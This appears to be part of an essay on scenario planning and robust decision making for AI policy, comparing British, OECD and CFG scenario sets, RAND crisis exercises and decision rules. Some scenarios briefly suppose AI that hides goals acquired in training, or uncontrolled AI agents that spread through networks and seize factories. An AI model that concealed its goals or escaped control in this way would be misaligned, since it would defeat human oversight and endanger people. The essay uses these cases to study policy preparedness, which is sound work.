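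### The British scenarios

GO-Science made its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, for the UK's AI Safety Summit that November. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes the procedure, which combined morphological analysis with workshops. The team chose five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. Each had two plausible extremes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other and kept the 13 combinations that were coherent and plausible. Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative, so the final choice favoured contrast over likelihood.

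The first set, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), deliberately left out any largely favourable future. Most of the experts consulted thought a good outcome would need government action, and the scenarios included none by the UK government.

The June 2026 update has six uncertainties, because GO-Science separated job losses from the use of AI. A scenario can now combine widespread use with low unemployment. The new set also includes a more hopeful future, Augmented Growth. Each scenario scores from 1 to 5 on every axis.

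| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and a high score for security means AI stays under control and causes less harm. The scores are relative to what seemed possible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI is substantially better than it was in June 2026.

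AI is equally capable in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but in Open Frontier anyone can download models almost as good as the best commercial ones, which helps both small businesses and criminals. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker can do. People stay involved in most of that work in Augmented Growth, but firms replace many of them in Transformation Economy. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 and hides goals that it acquired by accident during training.

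GO-Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. It assumes no policy response from the UK, so a department can see what might happen without its policy before judging what difference the policy would make. The Augmented Growth scenario partly departs from this assumption, because in it the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the UK, has agreed on safety standards.

### Testing one policy in five futures

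Suppose the Department for Education plans to help office workers who lose their jobs to AI by paying for a year's training in installing and auditing AI systems. To stress-test the plan, officials ask which features of each future would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to change in the plan. The middle column of this table comes from the GO-Science scenarios, and the verdicts are illustrative.

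| Scenario | Office work in 2030 | How the training scheme does |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI replaces mainly junior staff, and there are few new jobs in auditing it | Few people need it, and few of them find the intended jobs |
| Open Frontier | Technology, finance and professional firms lay off many people, with few well-paid new jobs | Many trainees compete for few jobs |
| Augmented Growth | Many new jobs involve installing or overseeing AI | It works as intended |
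| Transformation Economy | Half of those replaced find new work, often physical or face-to-face | It trains people for the wrong jobs while tax revenue falls |
| Take-Off | People approve AI recommendations that they struggle to understand | Trainees can't do the job properly |

The scheme works as intended in only one of the five futures. The department might respond by shortening the course and adding training for social care and skilled trades, which would help in both Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It could make these changes without deciding which future is most likely. But the verdicts are still judgments, because the scenarios don't specify how many trained auditors employers would hire. Another official could fill in the last column differently.

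The Department of Health and Social Care has done a fuller exercise, which GO-Science presents as a case study. The department assumed high capability and used only the three scenarios with more advanced AI. It reasoned that the important question for the health service was how to use such AI, even if the exact level of capability was uncertain. It extended each scenario further into the future and compared the effects on patients, staff and fairness. It then refined the scenarios using interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI sector.

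Dropping the two slower scenarios made the exercise more manageable but removed a useful test. In Slow Burn, one of the dropped scenarios, public opposition discourages some uses of AI in healthcare. A plan that relies on AI to shorten waiting lists could fail in that future, and the department's three scenarios might not reveal the problem.

The full British set has a related gap. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4, because GO-Science generally assumes that better AI will lead to more use. It acknowledges that laws, habits or limited access could prevent this. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to the missing combination, in which AI becomes very capable but organisations take decades to absorb it. The 2023 set did include such a future, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use.

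### Three sets compared

The OECD's scenarios of February 2026 are mainly about what AI will be able to do. Hobbs and colleagues describe four trajectories to 2030, each with a historical parallel. Progress Stalls resembles the speed of passenger aircraft, which stopped increasing around 1960. Progress Slows resembles the discovery of new antibiotics, which slowed after the easiest ones had been found. Progress Continues resembles computer chips, which kept improving at a steady rate for decades, and Progress Accelerates resembles the cost of reading DNA, which fell at an increasing rate.

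The four trajectories assume that AI's various abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. Eight variants relax that assumption. In one, AI reasons well but can't learn much on the job, and in another, it is excellent at digital work but poor at physical tasks. Hobbs and colleagues also list the evidence for and against each trajectory, so readers can see what they would have to believe to accept it.

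CFG's five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. They differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two possible endings. In Plateau, for example, the ending depends on an enormous training run that a company finishes in 2027. If the result disappoints, investors leave and people gradually learn to make good use of cheap, modest AI. If the run succeeds, a similar model soon becomes freely available, and criminals use it to automate hacking.

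| | GO-Science | OECD | CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axes | Six | One, capability, measured on nine scales | Two main axes, developed from nine yes-or-no questions |
| Futures | Five | Four, plus eight variants | Five, with two endings each |
| Slowest future | AI in 2030 is substantially better than in 2026 | AI in 2030 is about as capable as in 2025 | AI reaches technical limits and stays narrow |
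| Fastest future | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI matches people at most or all cognitive tasks, or exceeds them in one variant | AI accelerates its own development to superintelligence |
| Government action | None by the UK | Only as an influence on progress | Part of the stories |
| Main use | Testing policies | A technical baseline for other work | Discussing how decisions could lead to each outcome |

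A department testing a new law would find the British set easiest to use, because CFG's stories already include government responses. In one, the EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force. CFG's stories are more useful for asking when such a response would have to begin. The OECD's trajectories are more precise about the technology, but they contain too little about jobs or politics to test most policies on their own.

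The three sets are less independent than they look. Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, also advised GO-Science and CFG. The descriptions of AI in the British and OECD sets are often nearly identical. Similar ranges in all three are therefore weaker evidence than similar ranges from three groups that had never worked together.

### What players learn in a crisis exercise

People who read a scenario usually learn the cause of a crisis along with its effects. RAND runs exercises in which players have to act before they know the cause. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one such exercise, Robot Insurgency. Ten to sixteen people play senior officials who advise the US president on national security. An exercise takes two hours, and the players don't prepare for it.

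In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government doesn't know who is responsible. The players recommend a response. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

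The players found that the best responses to different attackers conflicted. If China was responsible, they wanted to mobilise quickly to deter it from further action, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They therefore looked for actions useful in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres. They also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but they weren't sure the government could, and they didn't know which critical infrastructure to disconnect first.

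A scenario writer could include all these difficulties, but would have to think of them first. In an exercise, players discover a gap when they ask for information or tools that the government doesn't have. They also have to recommend one of two conflicting responses while colleagues argue for the other, whereas a scenario's reader only sees the conflict.

Exercises are less reliable as evidence of how a real government would behave. Of the 50 players in the four runs, 17 were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the same group. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario between runs, which makes the groups harder to compare. The measures players want may not work either. Some suggested that shutdown switches would have to be built into the hardware, since an attacker might have compromised the software.

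Repeating the exercises should help, because a request that recurs among groups with different backgrounds is a better reason to develop something than a request from a single meeting. RAND's Rich Girven reports 52 runs of nine scenarios in a year. In one scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims that it already has AGI and asks the government for support. Groups that played this scenario kept asking for a credible way to check technical claims.

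### The slowest futures and the events of 2026

The lower end of a scenario set is useful only if AI could still turn out that way. In June 2026, GO-Science's minimum for 2030 was AI that supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". By the end of November, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled many other open questions in mathematics. Two of the five scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, use that minimum, so they now describe AI in 2030 that is weaker in an important respect than AI in 2026.

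Both slow scenarios describe AI as limited at producing new insights, which is hard to reconcile with the autumn's results. Someone could still defend the minimum by pointing out that a mathematician guided the Riemann proof and that breakthroughs in most other sciences need experiments.

AI passed the OECD's minimum even sooner. In Progress Stalls, AI in 2030 has a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a human expert four hours. GO-Science cites METR's figure of about 12 hours for February 2026, the month in which the OECD published its scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues had used information up to October 2025 and set the four-hour limit at double the level of that time, which was therefore about two hours. Going from two hours to twelve takes

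log₂(12 / 2) ≈ 2.6 doublings

At the previous rate of one doubling every seven months, that would have taken about 18 months. Under Progress Accelerates, each doubling is 10% faster than the one before, but it would still have taken about 17 months. On this one test, AI was briefly ahead of even the fastest trajectory. GO-Science warns that the test covers structured software tasks and doesn't directly measure messier work.

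Scenario writers often reply to such criticism by saying that they aren't making predictions. GO-Science adds that the real future will probably mix elements of several scenarios and that the bounds of its scenarios aren't absolute limits. That is a good answer only if the future falls somewhere between the scenarios. If it falls outside them, a department may prepare for a level of AI that is no longer possible unless the technology regresses.

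The slow scenarios still have some use. A hospital may refuse to let AI act alone however good it is at mathematics, so the low adoption in Slow Burn could happen. The problem is that each scenario gets a single capability score, which treats mathematics, office work and reliability as if they improve together. The OECD's variant AI as a Narrow Tool, in which general progress stalls but AI keeps improving at coding and proving theorems, fits the evidence better.

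Both minimums were too low, as were many of the experts' forecasts of AI's technical performance. More frequent updates would catch such errors earlier. GO-Science made its second set of scenarios more than two years after its first, in which it had warned that parts might soon become dated.

### Detail, likelihood and the choice of futures

The detail that makes a scenario easy to imagine also makes it less likely. In CFG's Plateau scenario, by early 2027 a European company has almost caught up with the leading AI developers, AI models have stopped improving much, and an American company is starting a training run five times larger than any public model has needed. If a story contains five such events, each with a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. People often judge the detailed story to be more likely than a vague one, a mistake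 psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

CFG includes this detail because AI changes so quickly that events in a single year could alter a government's options, and a vague account would miss such events. It advises readers to compare trends across the scenarios rather than rely on any one figure. GO-Science similarly says readers have to suspend disbelief to some extent.

This advice works best for people who read the whole set. In the experiments by Phadnis and colleagues, each expert first worked with just one scenario, assigned at random within professional groups. The experts became more favourable towards investments that were useful in their scenario and less favourable towards those that weren't, even though the random assignment gave them no evidence about which future was more likely. Teams that divide a set of scenarios among their members should therefore compare results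 before anyone makes a recommendation.

Leaving out likelihoods creates another difficulty when a government can't afford to prepare for everything. Suppose it can pay for only one of two projects. A backup communications network would prevent £600 million of damage in Take-Off and do nothing in the other four futures. A different project would save £100 million in each of those four and nothing in Take-Off. If *q* is the chance of Take-Off, the network is better when

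600q > 100(1 − q)

which means when *q* is more than one in seven, or about 14%. As with the minister's precaution, the government still has to judge whether the chance is above that line.

Even this calculation assumes that exactly one of the five futures will happen. GO-Science says the futures overlap and one could turn into another, so "the chance of Take-Off" has no precise meaning. The government would do better to estimate the chance of the event that would make the network valuable, such as an attack that disables normal communications.

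The writers leave likelihoods out for different reasons. Hobbs and colleagues think the evidence is too weak to support them. CFG considered including them but wanted readers to concentrate on each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it. Both positions are reasonable, and publishing numbers could lead departments to plan only for the most likely future. But the OECD paper shows that writers can give some guidance without numbers. The experts interviewed for it generally expected performance in line with the Progress Slows or Progress Continues scenarios, but accepted that a much wider range was plausible.

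The most serious weakness of scenario sets is that their writers decide which futures to include. CFG left out futures in which powerful models are free to download but cause no large-scale misuse. It said this was "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse were more relevant to policy. That choice suits people planning defences, but it makes the set a poor basis for deciding whether to ban such models.

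CFG and GO-Science try to limit this problem by consulting outsiders and publishing their methods. CFG lists its nine questions and gives examples of the combinations it rejected, so a critic can restore one and write its scenario. GO-Science changed its approach by adding Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture. Consultation helps less if the outsiders share the writers' assumptions. CFG's group included two members of the AI Futures Project and several other people who work on advanced AI and its risks, but excluded people with direct ties to industry. Robust decision making goes further by using a computer to search many simulated futures for those in which a policy fails.

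### Whether scenarios improve decisions

Much of the evidence that scenarios are useful is anecdotal. Besides Shell, a common example is the delivery company UPS. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, UPS managers decided to invest in retail locations because of a scenario about a deregulated global market. Nobody knows what they would have decided without it, and companies have little reason to publicise scenarios that led to bad decisions.

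Phadnis and colleagues cite a field study in which companies that used scenarios grew faster and made higher profits than those that didn't, but successful companies may have more time and money for planning. A company's results also depend on many things besides its planning method, and they can take decades to appear. Researchers have therefore mostly tested whether scenarios change people's judgments.

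The early experiments, which used students, had conflicting results. In one, business students gave wider ranges for their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. In another, psychology students became more confident in their forecasts of things like the world's population. Only the second experiment had a control group.

Phadnis and colleagues tested working experts, including executives, transport planners and company owners. They held workshops at American transport agencies that were choosing which roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next 30 years. Before seeing any scenario, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. They answered again after working with one scenario, and a third time after hearing how the investments had fared in all the scenarios.

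In the first workshop, 189 of 343 judgments (55%) had changed by the end. In the second, 198 of 285 (69%) had changed, though average confidence stayed at 81%. The experts also came to prefer more flexible ways of making some investments. The workshops had no control group because the agencies needed everyone's advice. Some answers would probably have changed after a day's discussion without scenarios. The figures also include judgments in which an expert only became more or less sure of the same recommendation.

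Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, studied four companies and found that participants tended to shift towards more intuitive decision-making. That could help when there is little data, but it could also make people more likely to trust a vivid story. The finding does not show that decisions got better.

The most relevant experiment is by Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. They asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and an uncertain future. One group used a computer tool that presented scenarios, and the other used a version that presented forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group was significantly more likely to choose strategies that worked across the whole range of futures. This seems to be mainly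 because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

Whether this counts as better judgment depends on the decision. Attention to the worst case is valuable if a fishery could collapse for good, but it can also lead a government to give up large benefits to avoid something very unlikely. An independent replication would be useful because Lempert has a stake in methods that favour such strategies.

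No comparable test exists for AI policy. GO-Science reports that departments across government have used its scenarios and regularly ask for them, which is evidence of demand. It could learn more by giving one group of officials the five scenarios and another a forecast, then asking both to revise the same policy. Reviewers who don't know which group wrote which version would then look for weaknesses in each.

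## Robust decision making, step by step

Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for choosing a policy when people can't agree on a forecast. RAND developed it around the turn of the millennium. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and use what they find to improve it. People choose the limits of the search, and the computer fills in the combinations between them, including many that nobody writing scenarios by hand would have thought of.

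Running a model many times is only part of the method. *Transportation Planning for Uncertain Times* (Lempert, Popper and Calvo Hernandez, 2022), a guide for American planners, describes an analyst who simulates many futures, weights them by probability and ranks policies by their average result. The guide classes this as conventional forecasting, because the ranking depends on the weights being right. An RDM analyst could use the same runs to find out how wrong the weights would have to be before a different policy came out best.

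The method has five steps. People frame the choice, simulate a policy in many possible futures, find where it fails, compare the trade-offs, then revise the policy or the futures and start again.

### Framing the choice

The Sacramento Area Council of Governments plans transport and land use for its part of California. With its 2016 plan, the council hoped to reduce greenhouse gas emissions by 2036 while making it easier for people to get around. RAND researchers and council staff later tested the plan using RDM. *Meeting Climate, Mobility, and Equity Goals in Transportation Planning Under Wide-Ranging Scenarios* (Lempert, Syme and colleagues, 2020) describes this work as an initial demonstration of the method.

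They began by sorting the problem into four lists, a scheme known as XLRM.

| List | In the Sacramento study |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties outside the planners' control (X) | Petrol prices, fuel economy, job growth, electric cars and three aspects of how people drive |
| Policy levers (L) | The 2016 plan, a charge for each mile driven, and support for electric cars |
| Relationships between actions and results (R) | A simple computer model of residents' travel |
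| Measures of success (M) | Two counts of emissions, the number of trips, and trips by people on low and middle incomes |

Smith (2019), in *Sacramento Area Council of Governments Peer Review*, reports on a meeting where planners from other agencies examined the study. The plan had to meet four daily targets. Total emissions from cars had to stay below 16,400 tonnes, and emissions as counted under California law below 13,100 tonnes. People had to make more than 11.8 million trips, including more than 3.75 million by people on low and middle incomes.

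### Running the futures

The council's usual travel model takes too long to run thousands of times, so the team built a much simpler one that divides residents into 450 groups by age, income, housing density and distance from public transport. Lempert and colleagues say this model would be unsuitable for forecasting but was useful for generating scenarios. The team took a low and a high value for each of seven uncertainties from published estimates and ran the model on 10,000 combinations.

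The plan met all four targets in only 12% of the runs. As Smith points out, this doesn't mean the plan has a 12% chance of success, because nobody had estimated how likely each combination was. The targets were also strict, because the team set each one at the value in the council's original forecast. A future that was even slightly worse than the forecast on one measure counted as a failure.

### Finding where the policy fails

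Scenario discovery is a computer search for simple descriptions of the futures in which a policy fails. It is easiest to understand with only two uncertainties. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply Boston, where the goal was a 95% chance of meeting all demand in any year. Lower rainfall makes this harder, as do higher temperatures, because more water evaporates. On a graph of rainfall against temperature, a single line separates the climates in which the existing reservoirs meet the goal from those in which they don't. Planners can then ask climate scientists which side of the line the future is likely to be on, which is easier to answer than exactly how warm and wet it will be.

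With many uncertainties, the failures may be scattered and no single line will separate them from the successes. The software therefore looks for "boxes", each defined by ranges of a few uncertainties, that contain many failures and few successes. Analysts judge the boxes by two ratios:

coverage = failures inside the boxes / all failures

density = failures inside a box / all runs inside that box

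Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs fail, and a box contains 240 runs, of which 150 are failures. Its coverage is 150/200, or 75%, and its density is 150/240, or about 63%. Analysts also want a few simple boxes that people can understand. These aims conflict, because a smaller box usually has a higher density but misses more of the failures.

In Sacramento, the team looked for the conditions under which the plan met all its targets. Four of the seven uncertainties mattered most.

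| Uncertainty for 2036 | Range tested | Council's forecast | Range in which the plan tends to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol price per gallon | $1 to $8 | $4.70 | Below $4.70 |
| Miles per gallon of petrol cars | 15 to 50 | 28.2 | Above 22 |
| Growth in jobs | 21% to 61% | 49% | 40% to 55% |
| Fall in driving when its cost rises by 1% | 0.026% to 0.762% | 0.24% | Above 0.17% |

The team described three scenarios in which the plan fails. Expensive petrol threatens the target for trips, while inefficient cars or rapid job growth threaten the targets for emissions. It mattered much less what share of cars were electric or whether today's young adults will keep driving less as they get older. Planners who disagreed about those two questions could set them aside for these targets. But which uncertainties are important depends on the goal. When the team halved the target for total emissions,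 only 6% of runs succeeded, and electric cars appear to have mattered more.

Even a good set of boxes is only approximate. Helgeson discusses a study of water supply in Southern California with 16 uncertainties. The analysts chose two boxes defined by just three of them: population growth, the cost of improving efficiency, and how much water people would save without any new policy. In one box the agency built too much supply, and in the other it built too little. Together the boxes covered 75% of the failures, but their densities were 63% and 61%, so more than a third of the runs in each weren't failures. The analysts also had only 500 runs, while even a single high and low value for each uncertainty would give 65,536 (2¹⁶) combinations.

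### Comparing trade-offs and revising the policy

Once people know when a policy fails, they can ask what they would have to believe to prefer a different one. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes an early RDM study of climate policy that compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of the two. The researchers tested the policies in 1,611 futures and measured each one's regret, the gap between its result and the best policy's result in the same future. The combination was better than the tax alone if two things were at least moderately likely: that climate change would do serious damage, and that markets would fall short of the textbook ideal in how new technologies spread. The last step of such a study is to search the remaining futures for counterexamples.

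A conventional analysis starts with judgments about probability. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* compares RDM with a full probabilistic analysis of whether to make an upgrade early. In the probabilistic analysis, the analysts made all their judgments at the start, and those judgments led them to recommend against an early upgrade. Anyone who rejected the judgments had little reason to accept the recommendation.

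*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) gives the clearest example of the benefit of revising a policy. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California, had made a 25-year plan in 2005 without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures and counted it as failing in any where the total cost, including shortages, was at least 20% above the forecast. It failed in about 120, mainly because of a combination of three conditions: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected.

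Reviewing the plan every five years and correcting it when necessary reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose to do this and to expand its water recycling and surplus water storage immediately, which left 25 failures. Taking every available measure at once would have removed almost all of them but been harder to carry out. RDM did not determine how much difficulty the agency should accept in exchange for fewer failures.

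Sacramento's planners considered replacing fuel taxes with a charge per mile and encouraging more electric cars. The outside reviewers thought the study advanced their profession, but pointed out that the simple model lacked the detailed geography of a normal travel model. They also asked what the council's board would do with 10,000 results, and noted that some regulations seem to require a single forecast.

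### Three worldviews and a lake

The Sacramento study had one set of goals, but Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, adapted RDM for people who disagree about what the problem is. They imagined a town, beside a clean lake, that is considering an economic development. The development would help some residents and harm others, and nobody knows how much pollution the lake can absorb before it reaches a tipping point.

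Lempert and Turner took three worldviews from cultural theory, which links people's attitudes to risk with their ideas about how society should work. Roughly, hierarchists trust experts and rules to manage nature, egalitarians think nature is fragile, and individualists trust markets and expect nature to recover. Lempert and Turner gave each worldview its own RDM analysis.

*Decision Support for Wicked Problems* (Lempert, 2021) explains how the analyses fit together. A policy is a formula with four settings: a target for pollution, how strictly to regulate pollution above the target, how strongly to respond to warnings, and how much job training to provide when unemployment rises. For each worldview, the computer searches for policies that can't do better on one goal without doing worse on another. It then tests each worldview's policy under the assumptions of the other two.

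The regret is the distance between the policy's result and the nearest of the best results possible in that world. If a policy falls 3 units short on water quality and 4 units short on jobs, its regret is √(3² + 4²), or 5. This lets analysts compare policies with several goals, but someone still has to choose the size of one unit for water quality and for jobs. People with different worldviews are likely to disagree about that too.

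The results go into a "utopia–dystopia matrix", with a row for each worldview's policy and a column for each worldview that might be right. The diagonal shows how well each group does if its policy is adopted and its worldview is right, and the other cells show what happens if its policy is adopted and its worldview is wrong. Lempert and Turner used the matrix to look for a compromise. They added a kind of policy that egalitarians would find more acceptable, in which regulation stays constant until the development pollutes less per unit of output, and then searched for versions that did well in several worldviews.

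The town is imaginary, so the study shows only that the calculation is possible. Linnerooth-Bayer asks whether such sophisticated tools might discourage people from taking part. She draws on a three-year project in an Italian town threatened by landslides, where researchers used 43 interviews to identify three accounts of the problem. One group blamed overdevelopment of the mountain and favoured parks and footpaths, another blamed heavier rain and favoured concrete barriers, and the third stressed the shortage of money and was open to relocating a few homes. Each group revised its account and designed its preferred solution with technical experts, and then the groups negotiated a compromise. They didn't use Lempert and Turner's method, though Linnerooth-Bayer thinks it could have helped them negotiate.

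### An invented choice about AI

Suppose a government is choosing among three AI policies. Under light rules, it leaves companies mostly alone. Under reporting, companies must disclose dangerous capabilities, and the government can tighten the rules if necessary. Under strict licensing, nobody may train a powerful model without permission. Officials score each policy from 0 to 100 in four futures. All the numbers are invented.

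| Policy | Slow and contained | Fast and controllable | Fast and hard to control | Slow with wide misuse | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 90 | 95 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| Reporting | 80 | 85 | 55 | 65 | 55 | 15 |
| Strict licensing | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 35 |

One way to choose without probabilities is maximin, which means taking the policy with the best worst score. Another is minimax regret, which means taking the policy with the smallest largest regret. If *u(a, s)* is the score of policy *a* in future *s*, the two rules are

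maximin: choose *a* to maximise minₛ u(a, s)

minimax regret: choose *a* to minimise maxₛ [best score in s − u(a, s)]

Maximin favours licensing, which never scores below 60. Minimax regret favours reporting, which is never more than 15 points behind the best policy, whereas licensing is 35 points behind if AI is fast and controllable.

Satisficing means looking for a policy that is good enough. If the pass mark is 50, reporting and licensing pass in all four futures. At 60, only licensing does. At 65, reporting passes in three futures, and the other two policies pass in two each. The result therefore depends on the pass mark, which somebody has to choose.

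The officials can also calculate what they would have to believe to prefer licensing. Let *p* be the chance that AI is fast and hard to control, and suppose the other three futures are equally likely. Licensing scores 15 points more than reporting in the hard-to-control future, and a total of 40 points less across the other three. Its expected score is higher if

15p > 40(1 − p)/3

which means when *p* is above about 47%. Two officials who put this chance at 5% and 40% could therefore both support reporting. To prefer light rules, someone would have to think that both of the bad futures are unlikely. If the two bad futures are equally likely, and so are the two good ones, light rules have the highest expected score only when the combined chance of the bad futures is below 22%.

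The next step is to revise. Reporting does worst when AI is fast and hard to control, so the officials might prepare emergency powers. Suppose this raises reporting's score in that future from 55 to 65 but lowers it by two points in each of the others. Its worst score is now 63 and its largest regret is 12, so it wins under both maximin and minimax regret. The officials no longer have to agree on which rule is right. A real government might not find such a convenient improvement, but looking for one is often more useful than arguing about the rules.

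### What counts as good enough

Mogensen and Thorstad examine the principle behind much of this work, which they call robust satisficing. It recommends the policy that performs acceptably across the widest range of futures or probabilities. Its main attraction is that it helps avoid policies that suit the most likely future but could be disastrous in another that the evidence doesn't rule out. A government that expected fast, controllable AI would choose light rules, which score 95 in that future but 10 if AI proves hard to control.

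Mogensen and Thorstad have a similar objection to rules based only on the extremes. Under maximin, a policy gets no credit for doing well in moderate futures. If two policies had the same worst score, and one was far better in every other future, they would rank equally under maximin.

It is less obvious why anyone should settle for "good enough" instead of looking for the policy that is best most often. The economist Herbert Simon recommended satisficing to people who come across their options one at a time, such as someone looking for a house, because continuing the search takes time and effort. In RDM, people usually compare the policies side by side, so this argument doesn't apply. Satisficing might even allow a government to choose a policy that is worse than another in every future, provided both are good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating "good enough" as a minimum requirement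 and using other grounds to choose among the policies that meet it.

They find a better argument for satisficing in the theory of voting. They treat each plausible set of probabilities as a voter, but the idea also works with the four invented futures. If each future counts as one vote for the policy that does best in it, light rules and licensing get two votes each and reporting gets none, even though reporting is a close second in three futures. Counting only first choices can also split the vote between similar policies. In their example, 60% of voters prefer a tax combined with a subsidy, and 40% prefer the tax alone. If there are two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split 30% to 30%, and the tax alone wins. This is a serious problem for policy analysis because analysts can divide any policy into as many versions as they like.

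Approval voting, in which voters support every option they find acceptable, avoids vote-splitting. Most people who approve of one combined policy would presumably approve of the other. Robust satisficing works the same way, but it avoids vote-splitting only if the standard for "good enough" is fixed. RDM analysts often define that standard by regret, which can change when someone adds a new option.

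Suppose an official in the invented case proposes shutting down all advanced AI. The proposal scores 100 in the future where AI is fast and hard to control, and 0 in the other three.

| Policy | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 60 | 90 |
| Reporting (original version) | 15 | 45 |
| Strict licensing | 35 | 35 |
| Shutdown | – | 95 |

Minimax regret now favours licensing instead of reporting, although neither policy has changed and the shutdown has the largest regret of all. One could reply that the shutdown proposal matters because it showed how much better the government could do if AI was hard to control. The developers of RDM also defend regret by arguing that decision makers want to avoid choices that will look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters much more that adding a losing option shouldn't change the winner.

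They also prefer a fixed threshold for catastrophes. If the planet became uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret, but it would still be a catastrophe. The same is true of an unavoidable loss of control of AI, so a government has good reason to report actual outcomes alongside regrets.

Mogensen and Thorstad don't reach a firm conclusion. They think the strongest remaining objection is that a voting method with no pass mark might be better than approval voting. They also note that the methods are too new, and their effects too slow to appear, for anyone to have good evidence that robust satisficing leads to better decisions. The fishery experiment tested which strategies people chose, not how well those strategies worked in real life.

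### Framing as the main contribution

Helgeson thinks philosophers who look for a new decision rule in this research will miss most of its value. Decision theorists usually start with a complete table of policies, futures and results, and ask how to choose a policy from it. Much of the research on deep uncertainty is about how to build that table. In the invented AI case, the choice between maximin and minimax regret matters less than whether the table includes the reporting policy or the future with widespread misuse.

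Helgeson also identifies some drawbacks of this approach. Scenario discovery divides futures by whether one policy, the base case, fails in them. The line on the Boston graph shows when the existing reservoirs are inadequate, but it may be a poor guide to when a larger system would be inadequate. The method also puts very different results in the same category, since a climate in which the city has a 90% chance of meeting demand counts as "too dry" along with one in which it has a 30% chance.

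A government that started with light rules would divide possible futures by how controllable AI is and how widely it is misused, because those conditions determine whether light rules fail. If it started with strict licensing, it would pay more attention to how much people lose from delay. Analysts can repeat this with each policy as the starting point, but then they have several tables of futures and no obvious way to choose between them. Most decision theorists assume that people will settle on one table before they decide.

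### Whether robustness hides a probability

Analysts who say that a policy works in a "wide range" of futures need some way to measure how wide that range is. If they count futures, they give each one the same weight, much as if all were equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad trace the idea to a 1972 definition of robustness whose creators acknowledged that it was equivalent to giving every outcome the same probability. This is awkward for a method meant to help people who can't agree on probabilities.

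Counting sets of probabilities leads to a similar problem. If a minister gives two experts' estimates equal weight, and the weights are credences about which expert is right, the minister has in effect adopted their average. Mogensen and Thorstad see a possible way out in denying that any single estimate is the correct one, so that the weights aren't probabilities. This doesn't help when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

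The Sacramento study shows how much can depend on the ranges. If the runs were spread evenly, 53% of them would have petrol below $4.70, about 80% would have fuel economy above 22 miles per gallon, 37.5% would have job growth between 40% and 55%, and about 80% would have a strong enough response to the cost of driving. The share that meets all four conditions is

0.53 × 0.80 × 0.375 × 0.80 ≈ 13%

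which is close to the 12% of runs that succeeded. If the team had tested petrol prices only up to $6 instead of $8, the share would have been about 18%. The plan would have appeared to succeed about 40% more often because of a decision about which prices were plausible.

Rules that don't count futures still depend on which futures the table includes. If the officials in the invented AI case removed the future in which AI is fast and hard to control, maximin would favour the original reporting policy, with a worst score of 65, over licensing, with 60. Leaving a future out has the same effect on their decision as giving it zero probability.

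The objection applies strongly to the claim that a policy is robust because it succeeded in 80% of the runs. It is weaker when analysts report the conditions in which a policy fails and leave others to judge how likely those conditions are. Testing a different maximum petrol price would change the share of successful runs but probably wouldn't move the $4.70 threshold much.

Testing a range can also expose an assumption hidden in a single forecast. For instance, two US government agencies estimated that the federal terrorism insurance programme would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues point out that both assumed Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. At almost any other level of compensation, the programme would have saved money.

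### Why AI is harder than water planning

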